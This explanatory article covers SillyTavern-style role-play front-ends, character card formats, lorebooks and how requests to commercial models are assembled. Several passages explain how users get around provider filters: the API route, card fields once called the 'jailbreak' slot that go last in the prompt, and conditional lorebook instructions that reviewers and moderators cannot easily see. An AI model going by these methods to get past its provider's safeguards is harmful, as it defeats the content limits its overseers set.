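# Role-play front-ends, character cards and shared jailbreak presets for commercial AI models

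## What are role-play front-ends, and how do they reach commercial models?

A role-play front-end is a program for holding conversations in character with a language model. It stores characters and past chats, assembles the text the model needs, sends it to the model and shows the reply. The model usually runs on computers belonging to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. SillyTavern, which hobbyists have developed since 2023, is one of the most widely used front-ends. Its users share characters and settings as files, and some of the settings contain text meant to get a model past its maker's limits.

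Much of what people do with these programs is ordinary make-believe. SillyTavern's *FAQ* gives the example of a Go instructor named Jubei in medieval Japan. The user can have a long talk with Jubei, go to the pub with him or pick a fight with some samurai, and the model writes Jubei's lines and narrates what happens next.

### Prompts, roles and keys

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Everything it reads before replying is the prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the prompt and reply can contain together. A model generally has no memory of earlier requests, so the front-end has to resend the conversation every time the user writes a message. Once a long story fills the window, the oldest messages have to be removed or summarized.

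A chat model's prompt also labels each message with a message role that shows who wrote it: system, user or assistant. User messages come from the person, and assistant messages are the model's earlier replies. The system prompt holds general instructions that come before the conversation, such as to answer briefly or to play a part.

Companies limit what their models write in two main ways. They train the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training, and they use a safety classifier, a separate model that checks the prompt or the reply and can block either one. A jailbreak is input designed to make a model produce what its provider has trained or instructed it to withhold. The classifier may still block a jailbreak that works on the main model.

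How much of the prompt a user controls depends on how they access the model. On a provider's own chat page, such as ChatGPT's, the provider writes the system prompt and the user can only add messages below it. Through the API, which lets a program send requests to the model, the caller writes nearly everything: the system prompt, the user's messages, and even the record of the model's earlier replies, which the user may have edited. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality*, based on interviews from 2023, reports that jailbreaking ChatGPT had become harder because users could not change its system prompt, so role-players left the chat page and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API instead.

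Moving to the API removes the provider's standing instructions but leaves its other safeguards in place. The model keeps its refusal training, and the provider can run a classifier on API traffic as easily as on its own chat page. The provider also knows which account is calling, because every request carries an API key, a secret code that links it to a paying customer.

### What SillyTavern is

SillyTavern runs on the user's own computer and opens in a web browser. It works on any machine that can run Node.js, a common tool for running JavaScript programs. SillyTavern is an interface and contains no language model, so the user must connect it to one before it can produce dialogue. Its documentation therefore recommends a graphics card only to people who also want to run a model at home.

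The front-end provides the tools for setting up and running conversations with the model. Each lasting conversation starts from a character card, a file that defines a character, a scenario or an assistant for some task. The user can add a lorebook, which is a set of background entries that go into the prompt when relevant, and a persona, which describes the user's role to the model. Group chats put several characters in one conversation. Extensions add pictures, voices, translation and web search. Presets are files of prompts and generation settings that work with any character.

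SillyTavern began in February 2023 as a fork of TavernAI 1.2.8, meaning a copy of that program's code that new developers took in their own direction. It now has over 300 contributors. Its developers call it a passion project and take no donations for the project itself. It is licensed under the AGPL-3.0, which lets anyone use and change the code on condition that changed versions stay open too. The developers describe its steep learning curve as part of the fun.

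Each user runs a separate copy of SillyTavern, so a company that objects to how people use it has no subscription to cancel and no central server to complain about. The company can act only on its own models and accounts.

### Four routes to a model

The simplest way to reach a commercial model is with the user's own API key. The user opens an account with a provider such as Google or Anthropic, creates a key and pastes it into SillyTavern. Each message then goes from the user's computer to the provider, which sees all of it. SillyTavern warns that companies selling access to their models log everything on their servers. The provider also controls every means of refusal. Its model can decline a request, a classifier can block it, and the company can close the account. SillyTavern saves the key in a file on the user's machine and by default hides it from view afterwards. Hiding it is sensible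 because anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money, and people trade such keys.

A second route goes through an aggregator, a company that sells access to many providers' models under one account. OpenRouter is the main example. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) explains that a buyer on OpenRouter switches models by changing one piece of text in the request, and pays the developer's posted price plus a small fee. At least two parties handle the text, OpenRouter and the company that runs the chosen model. Either of them can reject the request, and the model itself can also refuse it.

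But a refusal is less of an obstacle on this route, because a role-player can send the same scene to another model. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) counted more than four hundred models on OpenRouter and found that the average account had used more than five of them. Seven accounts in ten had used at least two providers. Some of the models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Other companies can then run the model on their own machines, and the original developer may never see the request.

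Hosted role-play sites are a third possibility. The front-end is a website, so the characters and chats are stored on someone else's server. Some sites run their own model, while others let users connect one. 404 Media describes one such site, Agnaistic, an open-source chat service that invites people to bring their own AI. If a user connects a commercial model to such a site, both the model provider and the site's operator could read the chats.

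The operator of a role-play site may be able to read users' chats. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that Noé Campo built a companion site called Seewa AI in three weeks. Seewa told users that all conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion, but Campo could open every one, and he read them to learn what kept people attached. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, a site where users could connect models of their choice, had also read many of the chat logs. Operators can refuse content too, by removing characters or banning users, in addition to anything the model's provider does.

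The last route avoids providers altogether. A user with a good enough graphics card can download an open-weight model and run it at home without an internet connection. Nobody else can see the text or refuse it. The only limit is whatever refusal training the model still has, which is not much of an obstacle. Luong told the Bureau that some OpenCharacter users connected open models with the guardrails stripped out, which would "pretty much say anything". An open model is only this private if it runs at home. SillyTavern also connects to the AI Horde, a free network of volunteers' computers, where the text passes through a stranger's machine.

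### Why users want commercial models, and where they meet filters

Running a model at home requires nobody's permission, but some role-players still use commercial models, mostly because they write better, or at least used to. SillyTavern tells newcomers that paid services are easy to start with and give the best prose, while self-hosted models write worse dialogue and are less creative. The hobbyists who spoke to 404 Media in 2023 agreed. One, who goes by Shiso Fox, called the big commercial models "Gods of RP", inventive and endlessly willing. Another thought the local models of the time took ten times the effort.

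Anthropic's Claude also attracted role-players because it could already take in 100,000 tokens at once, when OpenAI's standard models could take in only a few thousand. The difference hardly matters for a short question, but a role-player sends the character, the background and the whole story so far with every message. With a small window, the model loses the beginning of the story.

When 404 Media did its interviews, GPT, Claude and Google's Bard all had filters against sexual content, and the companies behind them banned users for repeated violations. A ban also revoked the user's API key, which cut them off from the model in every front-end at once. One bot maker described banning as already rampant, and several worried that publicity would make it worse.

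The filters block more than harmless romance. 404 Media found scenarios of rape, incest and the grooming of minors on one character-sharing site, and it is hard to imagine a large company agreeing to write those. But a filter broad enough to stop such scenes can also frustrate users by blocking a kiss.

That complaint comes up constantly in a much larger and more recent study, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). It covers Character.AI, a site where people create characters and talk to them through the company's own model. The researchers collected the descriptions of 5.76 million characters and analysed 2,468 of them, some chosen for popularity and some at random. They also read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums where users talk about the site.

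Some of those users received sexual or romantic content they didn't want. Characters turned romantic without any prompting, occasionally in the middle of a story about parents and children. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Another was badly upset when a character described sexual coercion. But Kieserman and colleagues far more often found users complaining that the filter was too strict. It cut off replies halfway through or flagged cuddling, and many users believed that tighter filtering had made the characters duller and more forgetful. Some asked each other for ways around the filter and showed off their successes.

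So users want control over the content more than sexual content as such, and a front-end that lets them write the system prompt gives them that control. The evidence is limited, because people who post on Reddit about a site are more likely than most to have a grievance, and the study had access only to the descriptions that conversations start from, not to the conversations themselves. Character.AI, unlike SillyTavern, also doesn't let users write the whole prompt. Still, the motives look much like those 404 Media heard about three years earlier.

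Providers have sometimes acted against a whole site instead of individual users. In 2023 OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist letter to Janitor.ai, a site with more explicit characters than Character.AI's. The site's terms already forbade illegal content, sexualised minors, bestiality and sexual violence, but according to 404 Media the letter still forced the administrators to host their own model. The site stayed open, and in 2026 it ranked first, ahead of SillyTavern, in OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings*, a list of the role-play services that send OpenRouter the most traffic.

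Character.AI also became stricter in November 2025, when it stopped people under 18 from chatting with its characters after several lawsuits over serious harm to young users. Kieserman and colleagues had suggested that heavy restrictions might send users to less regulated platforms, and by June 2026 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found small developers recruiting such users. Dennis Colley, who runs a site called HereHaven, said he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI, and estimated that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Campo kept a working list of over 40 Reddit pages on which to promote Seewa. Luong got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit by hand and paying a few TikTok influencers, and OpenCharacter later reached 100,000.

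The developers reported these numbers themselves, and Seewa had fewer than 400 users when the Bureau spoke to Campo, so the small sites together may have attracted only a fraction of those who left. Still, the numbers show that a strict filter can drive people to such sites. A teenager who moves from Character.AI to a site run by one person gets looser limits and usually only has to tick a box to pass the age check, and the operator may be reading their chats.

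### How much role-play there is

The best public figures on role-play use come from OpenRouter, which counts tokens, not people. Zhang and colleagues give the most recent ones, for May 2025 to October 2026. Role-play made up 9.7% of the tokens that OpenRouter had sorted by subject, behind programming (50.7%), technology and science. The whole platform was carrying 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, up from 12 billion in February 2024.

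Token counts also make role-play look smaller than it would in a count of users or messages. A request to a coding tool often includes more than 20,000 tokens of code, far more than most other requests. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, reports that programming rose from about 11% of tokens early in 2025 to over half by the end of that year. Role-play's share of tokens could therefore fall a long way even if no one stopped role-playing.

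The same study found that role-play accounted for about 52% of all tokens going to open-weight models. In May 2025, closed models, which people can reach only through a company's API, handled around 70% of role-play traffic. Later in the year their share had fallen to 42%, and open-weight models from outside China handled about as much. Aubakirova and colleagues think lighter filtering is part of the appeal of open-weight models. That seems likely, but their data can't confirm it, because price would produce the same pattern. They also found that role-play is one of the cheapest uses per token, and open models tend to be cheap.

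SillyTavern users still use commercial models, even though they now have plenty of alternatives. OpenRouter's *SillyTavern* page, an undated snapshot, lists the ten models that the program's users called most in the current month, with about 245 billion tokens between them. Google's and Anthropic's models took about 73 billion of those, or about 30%, with Gemini 4 Argon ranked second and Claude Opus 5.5 tenth. The rest went to models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi.

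Role-players are also slow to switch models. Zhang and colleagues found that, as newer models arrive, a leading model loses half its share of programming use in nine weeks but takes about seven months to lose half its share of role-play use.

These figures leave out a lot of usage. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the tokens that language models process worldwide each month, and that developers and other sophisticated users are probably over-represented among its customers. OpenRouter's data excludes SillyTavern users who send requests straight to Anthropic with a personal key, people who run a model at home, and people who talk to characters on a site with its own model.

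Aubakirova and colleagues give a rough breakdown of what people write. Nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. This supports the view that much of the hobby is ordinary fiction, though the true adult share is probably higher than 15%. An automatic classifier labelled about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount, and people with something to hide may well have declined. The classifier also read no more than the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In a request from a front-end, those characters are likely to be instructions or a description of the character, so a scene that turns sexual much later could still count as a game.

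What people use role-play for varies by platform. Luong told the Bureau that most chats on OpenCharacter were romantic or sexual. On Character.AI, 63% of the most popular characters in Kieserman and colleagues' sample had an intimate relationship to the user, ranging from marriage to a secret crush. But 39% of the popular characters and 57% of the random ones came from existing games, comics and shows, and many people posting on Reddit wanted help with a plot or with writer's block. One who loved the Victorian era could not find a good character to explore it with.

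## What is in a character card, and how are cards shared?

SillyTavern users can write their own characters and share them as files called character cards. A card usually looks like an ordinary portrait. 404 Media's reporter saved a picture of a talking train from a website, opened it in SillyTavern and was soon chatting with the train, because the picture file contained everything the front-end needed to run the character.

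### How a picture can hold a character

A PNG image file consists of blocks called chunks. Most of the data describes the picture, but the format also allows text chunks, which normally hold things like a comment or a legal disclaimer. Each text chunk has a keyword of up to 79 bytes, a separator and the text. Exiv2's *The Metadata in PNG files* explains that programmers may invent new keywords. Hobbyists did this to store character data in image files. An image viewer ignores the extra text and shows the portrait as usual.

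The character starts as JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field's name with its contents. The front-end converts the JSON to base64, which represents any data with 64 common letters, digits and symbols. This kind of text chunk accepts only a limited Latin character set, so without base64 a card in Japanese would come out garbled. Anyone can turn base64 back into readable text, since it isn't encryption.

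In a copy of SillyTavern's source code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, the program then deletes any character data already in the picture and adds the new text under the keyword "chara", just before the end of the file. To open a card, it looks for the keyword and decodes what follows.

Many websites and messaging apps recompress pictures and discard the metadata, which removes the character data and leaves only the portrait. People can avoid this by sharing the plain JSON file, but motioneffector's *File Formats*, the documentation of a programming library for cards, describes PNG as the most common format.

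### The six original fields

No company owns the card format. The specifications for versions 1 and 2 are in a GitHub repository belonging to the user malfoyslastname, whose *character-card-utils* provides code for reading, checking and converting cards.

Version 1 has six fields. Here is how they might look for Jubei, the Go instructor from SillyTavern's FAQ:

| Field | Jubei's card |
|---|---|
| Name | Jubei |
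| Description | Jubei is 61 and teaches Go in a small town in medieval Japan. He has a bad knee from his years as a soldier. He knows every innkeeper in town and owes money to most of them. |
| Personality | Patient at the board, impatient everywhere else |
| Scenario | The user has walked for two days to ask for lessons and arrives in the rain. |
| First message | Jubei slides the door open and looks at your wet sandals before he looks at you. "You're late. Sit down. Black plays first." |
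| Example messages | When a student asks if a move was good, Jubei answers, "It was quick," and hands back the stone. |

The example messages in a card are short pieces of dialogue. Authors write placeholders for the names of the user and the character, and the front-end fills them in, so the same card works for any user.

According to SillyTavern's *Character Design*, a card's name, description, personality and scenario go to the model with every request. The first message is added once, at the start of the chat, and the example dialogue stays only until the conversation needs the space. SillyCard, a guide for card writers, therefore suggests checking whether the examples are still in the prompt when a character stops sounding like them.

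The permanent fields also take up space in the context window. SillyTavern gives the example of a 1,000-token character on an old model with a 2,048-token window, where the card fills about half the window and leaves room for about three exchanges. Current commercial models have far larger windows, but Notion's *Tips of the mausoleum*, a hobbyist's guide, advises beginners to keep the permanent text under 2,000 tokens and suggests a quarter of the window as the upper limit for longer cards.

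The first message has a large effect for its length because the model tends to continue in the same style. SillyTavern recommends a long one, since a character that opens with a single line is likely to keep writing single lines. Shiso Fox, one of the card makers who spoke to 404 Media, found that training on human feedback makes models so focused on inferring what the user wants that they become passive. He thinks the best cards correct for this by giving the story a direction.

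Chatbot Manager's *Anatomy of a V1 Character Card, Tips and Tricks* (2025) lists some common mistakes. One is to give a character conflicting traits without context, such as someone who is shy but always talks first. Another is to fill the scenario with backstory when it should set up the present moment.

### Version 2 and the right to give instructions

The six fields were enough for most characters, but they allowed only one opening message and had no separate place for instructions. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) describes what the second version added.

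Several of the additions are conveniences. Alternate greetings let the user choose how the story starts, so Jubei could also be waiting at the pub. An embedded lorebook might include a paragraph about the innkeeper he owes most. Creator's notes are for the person using the card. The copy of SillyTavern's interface hosted by jsDelivr lists them under metadata that it doesn't send to the model. Other fields hold tags, the author's name and a version number.

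The other two additions are a system prompt and post-history instructions, which go after the conversation, shortly before the model's reply. Both fields contain directions for the model's behavior. Jubei's system prompt might include "Explain each Go move in plain language," and his post-history instructions might include "Do not decide what the user's character does."

Users normally have a system prompt and post-history instructions in their own settings already, so the format needs a rule for which text applies. According to Docs.rs' *chara_card 0.4.1*, the documentation of a programming library for cards, the front-end must replace both with the card's versions by default, though it may offer other arrangements as options. The card's author can include a placeholder that brings the user's original text back in.

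Many people used the second field for jailbreaks, as its older name shows. Docs.rs calls the user's text in that position the "global jailbreak prompt", and older SillyTavern documentation also refers to a jailbreak defined by the card. With the right settings, SillyTavern placed that jailbreak at the end of the prompt, as the last user message. A person could therefore download what looked like a picture of a character and also get a jailbreak. The field works just as well for other instructions, such as a limit on the length of replies.

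SillyTavern lets users decide whether to use a card's instructions. Its *User Settings* describes two switches, one for the card's system prompt and one for its post-history instructions. If the user turns them off, their own text stays in place.

But those switches cover only two fields. A card's author can also write instructions in the description, which goes to the model every time, and could already do so in version 1. SillyTavern also supports a "character's note", which the card stores among its extra data. Hugging Face's *characters.js*, another file from the copied source code, shows that by default the program inserts this note four messages from the end of the chat, with the system role. Cards could therefore carry instructions before version 2, which gave those instructions their own fields and, by default, priority over the user's.

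Anyone can read these instructions in SillyTavern's character editor before starting a chat, though many probably don't. The program also has a Spoiler Free Mode, which hides the character's definitions from users who don't want to know the plot in advance.

Card makers disagree about whether to use the new fields. The developers of Tavo, another front-end, recommend a card-level prompt for authors who don't want a generic preset to flatten the character's personality. Tavo's *Main Prompt* (2025) lists emotional depth, romantic immersion and obedience among the things an author might want to emphasise. But sunflower-seedss, who publishes characters on two hosted sites, gives nearly the opposite advice about author's notes, a similar field for instructions. They say a card should leave out prose-style rules and jailbreak commands because users bring their own system prompts, and that explicit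 sexual instructions will skew the story for everyone. Leaving these instructions out seems better for a file that strangers will use with models the author has never tried.

### Version 3

Version 3 mostly adds material that accompanies the character. Docs.rs' *chara_card 0.3.1* lists images and other assets, a nickname, creator's notes in several languages, links to sources, greetings for group chats, and dates of creation and modification. Version 3 also gives card writers more control over lorebook entries. christophera's *Character Cards as Community Evolved Persona Specification* explains that a writer can delay an entry until the conversation reaches a certain number of turns, or choose where it appears in the prompt. Cards with many images can use CHARX, a zip file that contains the card and its assets.

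Support for version 3 is uneven. Talemate's *Character Card Import* describes only basic import of version 3 cards, without the features specific to that version. SillyTavern's code writes the character into the picture twice, once as version 2 and once with the version label changed, under a new keyword, "ccv3". It reads the "ccv3" copy first when it opens a card. motioneffector's *Format Compatibility* describes a similar arrangement, which lets older programs open a new card without using its newer fields.

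Some programs also create files that break the rules. In May 2026, the developer of the Rust library described in the Docs.rs pages tested files from RisuAI, another front-end. Some had several assets with the same name, and one had its creation date in milliseconds and its modification date in seconds. The library accepts such files anyway, because rejecting them would mostly hurt the people who had downloaded them.

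Cards can also store program-specific data in a field called "extensions". Luker, a front-end compatible with SillyTavern, uses this field for memory settings and small apps. Luker's *Character Card Developer Guide* says that SillyTavern ignores any data it doesn't recognise.

### How card sites work

Chub AI is one of the main places where people share cards. When 404 Media described it in 2023, authors filled in a form and chose tags, which ranged from popular ones like "romance" and "human" to "jellyfish". Many added a portrait made with an image generator or taken from someone else's fan art. Cards were free to download, and a connected service called Chub Venus let people chat with the characters in the browser.

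Users can search by tag and filter out sexual material. Zeabur, a company that sells hosting for SillyTavern, calls Chub the most popular source of SillyTavern cards, though it gives no figures. Quality varies a lot, and SillyCard advises people to read the description and previews before downloading.

SillyTavern can also import a character directly from Chub. The code, in another file on Hugging Face, requests the character's fields, arranges them as a version 2 card and builds a new PNG on the user's computer. It renames some fields, so Chub's "personality" becomes the card's description and Chub's "description" becomes the creator's notes. The import automatically includes the card's system prompt and post-history instructions.

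Some card authors also recommend a model. The Notion guide suggests naming suitable large-context models in the tagline of any card longer than 3,000 or 4,000 tokens. The user still chooses the model, but a recommendation can be useful because the author may have tested the character on only one, and a character that is funny on that model may be dull on another.

### Portable cards and platform characters

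Character.AI filters conversations and can also reject characters. Chatbot Manager's *Clone / Import* warns that even copies of existing characters can fail Character.AI's content rules, and that the site rejects characters with self-harm settings. SillyTavern does no such check when someone opens a card. The only review comes from the site that hosts the card, if there is one, and from the provider of the model the user connects.

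JanitorAI falls between the two. People create and use characters on the site, and JanitorAI's *The Basics* sets rules for those characters, including a ban on explicit portraits. But the site also accepts character cards, and if an author uploads one as the portrait, it offers to fill in the character form from the text inside the card.

Because cards are portable, users can keep a character when a site closes or changes its rules. They can open the card in another front-end, or even in a general chat program such as the terminal-based one in Docs.rs' *chabeau 0.7.3*. However, authors lose control of their work. A correction made on a platform reaches everybody, but old copies of a card keep the mistake until their owners download a new one.

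A shared card does not include the user's conversations. SillyTavern stores chats separately and has a function that removes the link to the current chat before sharing. It includes the character's main lorebook in the shared card, but leaves out additional lorebooks and the user's private notes.

### What removal can achieve

When a site removes a card, the card no longer appears in its search results and new users can no longer import it from there. If the site has its own chat, it can also stop conversations with the character. Removal can matter a great deal for cards like the child-grooming scenarios that 404 Media found on Chub, because people are much less likely to come across a card that no public site lists.

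Removing a card from a site doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. SillyTavern saves every card as a PNG in the user's folder and opens it from there, without needing permission from the original site. Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere and change the author's name, which is a line of text in the card.

Sites may also struggle to recognise a card when someone uploads it again. SillyTavern resizes portraits by default and writes the character data back into the picture, so a copy can differ from the original file even if nobody has edited the text. A site that compares whole files would miss such a copy, so it would need to compare the text inside.

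The model's provider has more power than the card site over remaining copies of a card. Unless the user runs a model at home, the provider can refuse to continue the scene, whichever image the card's text came from.

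## How does a front-end build the request that the model receives?

Suppose a user opens Jubei's card and plays Hana, a merchant's daughter who wants to learn Go. They type, "Hana bows, puts her bag down by the door and asks Jubei whether the innkeeper is still angry with him." When they press Enter, SillyTavern inserts this sentence into a much longer request, which it builds from scratch for every reply.

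According to SillyTavern's *Prompts*, the rest of the request can include instructions, descriptions of both characters, background about the world, summaries of earlier events, web search results and the conversation so far. Much of this text stays the same between messages, but some appears only under certain conditions.

### The usual order

Users can change the order of the parts, but SillyTavern comes with a default. It appears in Nanny7's copy of *PromptManager.js*, one of the program's source files. In Hana's chat, the parts might look like this:

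| Part | In Hana's chat |
|---|---|
| Main prompt | An instruction to write Jubei's next reply |
| Lorebook entries placed before the character | A paragraph about the innkeeper |
| Persona | Who Hana is and what she wants |
| Character description and personality | Jubei's age, his bad knee and his temper |
| Scenario | Hana has walked for two days to ask for lessons |
| Lorebook entries placed after the character | A paragraph about the town's Go tournament |
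| Example dialogue | A few lines in Jubei's voice |
| Chat history | Jubei's greeting, everything since then, and Hana's question |
| Post-history instructions | Final directions for the reply |

The request also has two optional slots between the scenario and the second group of lorebook entries. One is an auxiliary prompt, which is empty until the user writes one. The other, which is off by default, asks the model to add anything it already knows about the character, so it would be more useful for Sherlock Holmes than for Jubei.

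SillyTavern's *Prompt Manager* describes the screen where users drag the parts of the request to reorder them, switch them off or add new ones. The front-end can also insert short messages that mark where the background ends and the chat begins, so that the model doesn't treat the example dialogue as part of the story.

The chat history has to fit into the space the other parts leave. When the prompt is nearly full, the code in Nanny7's copy warns the user if the history has shrunk to 1,500 tokens, and gives a stronger warning at 500. By then, the request may still include details about Jubei's knee but leave out most of what happened in the chat an hour ago.

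Some APIs accept one continuous text instead of a series of labelled messages. SillyTavern's *Context Template* describes the template that the front-end fills in for these APIs. The card, persona and lorebook text normally come first, followed by the example dialogue and the chat. If the template has no place for a field, the front-end leaves it out, so a card can have a scenario that the model never receives. SillyTavern can also end the text with the character's name and a colon, which makes a line from that character the natural continuation.

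### Placeholders

Like character cards, SillyTavern's default main prompt uses placeholders for the names. For this chat it becomes "Write Jubei's next reply in a fictional chat between Jubei and Hana."

Placeholders can insert more than names. SillyTavern's *Macros* lists placeholders for the current time, the time since the user last wrote, a dice roll and a random choice from a list. An author could use the random choice to set the weather to rain, snow or clear skies. One version chooses again every time, so the weather could change mid-scene, while another keeps its choice for the rest of the chat.

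Authors can also store values and set conditions. For example, a card could have the front-end count the games Hana has won and add a line about Jubei's grudging respect once she reaches three. Authors can leave comments too, which the front-end removes before sending the prompt. The text the model receives can therefore differ from the text in the card, even if nobody has edited it.

### Roles

The front-end also has to give each part of the request a message role. The main prompt and post-history instructions have the system role by default, and the card's description normally does as well. When users add their own prompt, they can give it the system, user or assistant role.

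The front-end attaches the role label to each message, so a message with the user role may contain text that the user has never typed or even read. For example, SillyTavern usually sends post-history instructions with the user role if the API doesn't support the system role. In that case, the last "user" message in the request is a standing instruction, and Hana's question comes earlier.

If the user presses Send with an empty text box, SillyTavern can send a stock message from its settings, so even the last line of the chat may not be something the user wrote.

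Providers also differ in where they accept system messages. For Claude and Gemini, SillyTavern can merge the system messages at the start of the prompt into a separate system field. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, also accept system messages partway through a conversation. This gives a front-end another way to send instructions late in a long chat, with the same authority as the opening system prompt.

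### Insertion depth and why position matters

Users can also insert text into the chat history at a chosen depth, which SillyTavern counts from the end of the conversation. Text at depth 0 comes after the last message, and text at depth 1 comes just before it. In Nanny7's copy of the code, the default depth for a new insertion is 4.

Text inserted at a fixed depth stays the same distance from the end as the conversation grows. If Hana's user adds a reminder at depth 4 that Jubei's knee is hurting today, the reminder will still be four messages from the end after another hundred messages. The main prompt stays at the top, so it gets further from the reply with each new message.

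In the developers' experience, text near the end of the prompt has more influence. SillyTavern's *Author's Note* describes a note that users can insert into a particular chat, and says the note has more impact the closer it is to the bottom of the prompt. Post-history instructions usually come last. According to SillyTavern, models usually give these instructions priority over the main prompt, so they can override it.

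SillyTavern's developers say that changing the main prompt has a limited effect once a chat has some history, because the model imitates the earlier messages, much as it imitates a card's first message. They suggest putting new instructions near the end, correcting the old messages or testing the change in a fresh chat.

This advice comes from frequent users of the program, who don't publish measurements with it. They also tell users to experiment, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. It would be a mistake to assume that the last instruction in a prompt always overrides the earlier ones.

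The position of text in the prompt can also affect cost. Providers can store a processed copy of the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for the next request, as long as that beginning stays the same. Anthropic points out that adding a system message at the end leaves the stored part valid. A lorebook entry near the top would change the beginning whenever it appeared or disappeared, so the provider would have to reprocess more of the prompt.

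### How lorebooks choose their text

Lorebooks began as a way to cope with limited memory. The help page *What happened to Worlds and World Info?*, from the text adventure game AI Dungeon, describes a model that could process only about 1,000 words at once, so the game added relevant background to the text before sending it to the model. Modern models can read far more, but a large fictional world can still contain more background than a scene needs.

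Jubei's lorebook might contain an entry with the keyword "innkeeper" and this text: "The innkeeper, Sato, has not forgiven Jubei for breaking two cups and has banned him from the town's Go tournament." SillyTavern's *World Info* explains how the front-end decides whether to include an entry.

SillyTavern starts by collecting the active lorebooks. A lorebook can belong to the character, the persona or a single chat, or it can apply to every chat. SillyTavern then scans the most recent messages for keywords. The user sets how many messages it scans, such as the last two. Hana's new message contains the word "innkeeper", so the entry matches.

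By default, the search ignores capitalization and matches only whole words, so the keyword "king" doesn't match "liking". Authors can also write search patterns that cover several phrasings. An optional extension compares the meaning of the recent messages with that of each entry, without a keyword. SillyTavern warns that users can't predict exactly which entries this method will choose.

The scan can also include text outside the conversation, such as the persona or the card's description. It can even include the creator's notes, so a word in those notes can bring an entry into the prompt even though the model usually doesn't receive the notes themselves.

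After finding a match, SillyTavern checks any other conditions the entry's author has set. The author can require a second keyword, or exclude the entry if some other word is present. The author can also limit an entry to certain characters or to chats that have reached a certain length, or give it a probability, such as a 50% chance of being included when its keyword appears. If several matching entries belong to one group, SillyTavern picks only one.

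Entries can also trigger each other. In SillyTavern's example, one entry describes Bessie, a cow who is friends with Rufus, and another describes Rufus, a dog. With this feature on, a message that mentions only Bessie adds both entries. Similarly, Sato's entry mentions the tournament, so Hana's question about an innkeeper can add a paragraph about tournament rules.

The chosen entries then have to fit into a token budget. SillyTavern adds entries that are always active first, followed by those with higher order numbers. Entries whose keywords appear directly in the chat take priority over those that another entry triggered. Once the budget is used up, SillyTavern omits the rest, even if their keywords are in the latest message.

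The *World Info Encyclopedia*, an undated guide by kingbri, Alicat and Trappu, gives the default budget as 25% of the context window, and one of the three uses 45%. In a 100,000-token window, 25% would be 25,000 tokens, over ten times the 2,000 that the Notion guide advises for a card's permanent text.

Finally, the front-end inserts each entry's text at the position set for that entry, such as before or after the character's description, or at a chosen depth in the chat. An entry at a chosen depth also has a message role. Among entries in the same position, those with higher order numbers go closer to the end of the prompt, where SillyTavern's developers expect them to have more impact.

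### Entries that give instructions

An entry can describe the world or tell the model what to do, and nothing in this process checks which it does. SillyTavern's developers encourage people to use entries for more than lore, and say that an entry can insert anything into the prompt. They list managing different system prompts for different situations as a common use. motioneffector's *Lorebooks & Decorators* likewise lists instructions among the things an entry can contain.

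For example, Jubei's lorebook could have an entry with the keyword "board" and the text "During a game, keep replies under 80 words and always name the move." When Hana sits down at the board, this instruction enters the prompt. After she and Jubei have talked about something else at the pub for a while, the instruction drops out. The model receives different instructions in the two scenes, although the user hasn't changed any settings.

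Authors can keep an entry active for a number of messages after its keyword appears, then make it unavailable for a while. In SillyTavern's example, an entry activates at message 1, stays in the prompt through message 4, and can't return until message 7. motioneffector also describes entries that switch off after their first use.

Other parts of the prompt can also be included in some requests and left out of others. SillyTavern lets users insert an author's note into every fourth message instead of every message. Prompts and lorebook entries can also depend on which button the user presses, so an instruction might apply when the user asks for a different version of a reply but not when they send a new message.

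Reading a card or preset once doesn't fully show what the model will receive. The card may contain only some of the lorebook entries that will be active, and the preset adds its own instructions. Even someone with all the files can't tell which entries will appear together without knowing what the user and the model will write.

Entries that trigger by chance are also harder to test. One example from SillyTavern is an entry with a 1% chance of waking an Elder God whenever somebody mentions its name. After ten mentions, there is still about a 90% chance that the god has not woken, so a reviewer who mentioned the name ten times would probably conclude that the entry does nothing.

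Reading a file on its own can make it look worse than it is, because an alarming entry may be switched off or its keyword may never come up. The best evidence of what the model received for a particular reply is the finished prompt, after the front-end has replaced the placeholders and chosen the entries. SillyTavern lets users view this prompt through an icon next to the reply, an extension or the program's logs. However, a site that reviews a card before publication has no finished prompts to read unless it runs some conversations itself.

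### A request in numbers

The user may have typed little of the request that the model receives. In an invented example, Hana's new message is 25 tokens long, and her request also contains a main prompt, Jubei's card, her persona, two lorebook entries of 80 tokens each, the chat and some final instructions.

| Part (illustrative) | Tokens | Share of request |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main prompt | 20 | 0.5% |
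| Character card | 400 | 10.8% |
| Persona | 50 | 1.4% |
| Two lorebook entries | 160 | 4.3% |
| Earlier chat history | 2,975 | 80.6% |
| New message | 25 | 0.7% |
| Post-history instructions | 60 | 1.6% |
| **Total** | **3,690** | **100%** |

The new message is about 0.7% of the request. The post-history instructions that follow it are more than twice as long. In a longer chat with 30,000 tokens of history, the same message would be less than 0.1%.

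So a moderator who sees only the typed message can tell little about what someone has asked the model to write. "Yes, go on" could continue a Go lesson or a scene that the provider forbids. A harmless message can also look alarming. If Hana writes that she is going to kill everything in the corner, the moderator might worry, but Go players routinely talk about killing a group of stones.

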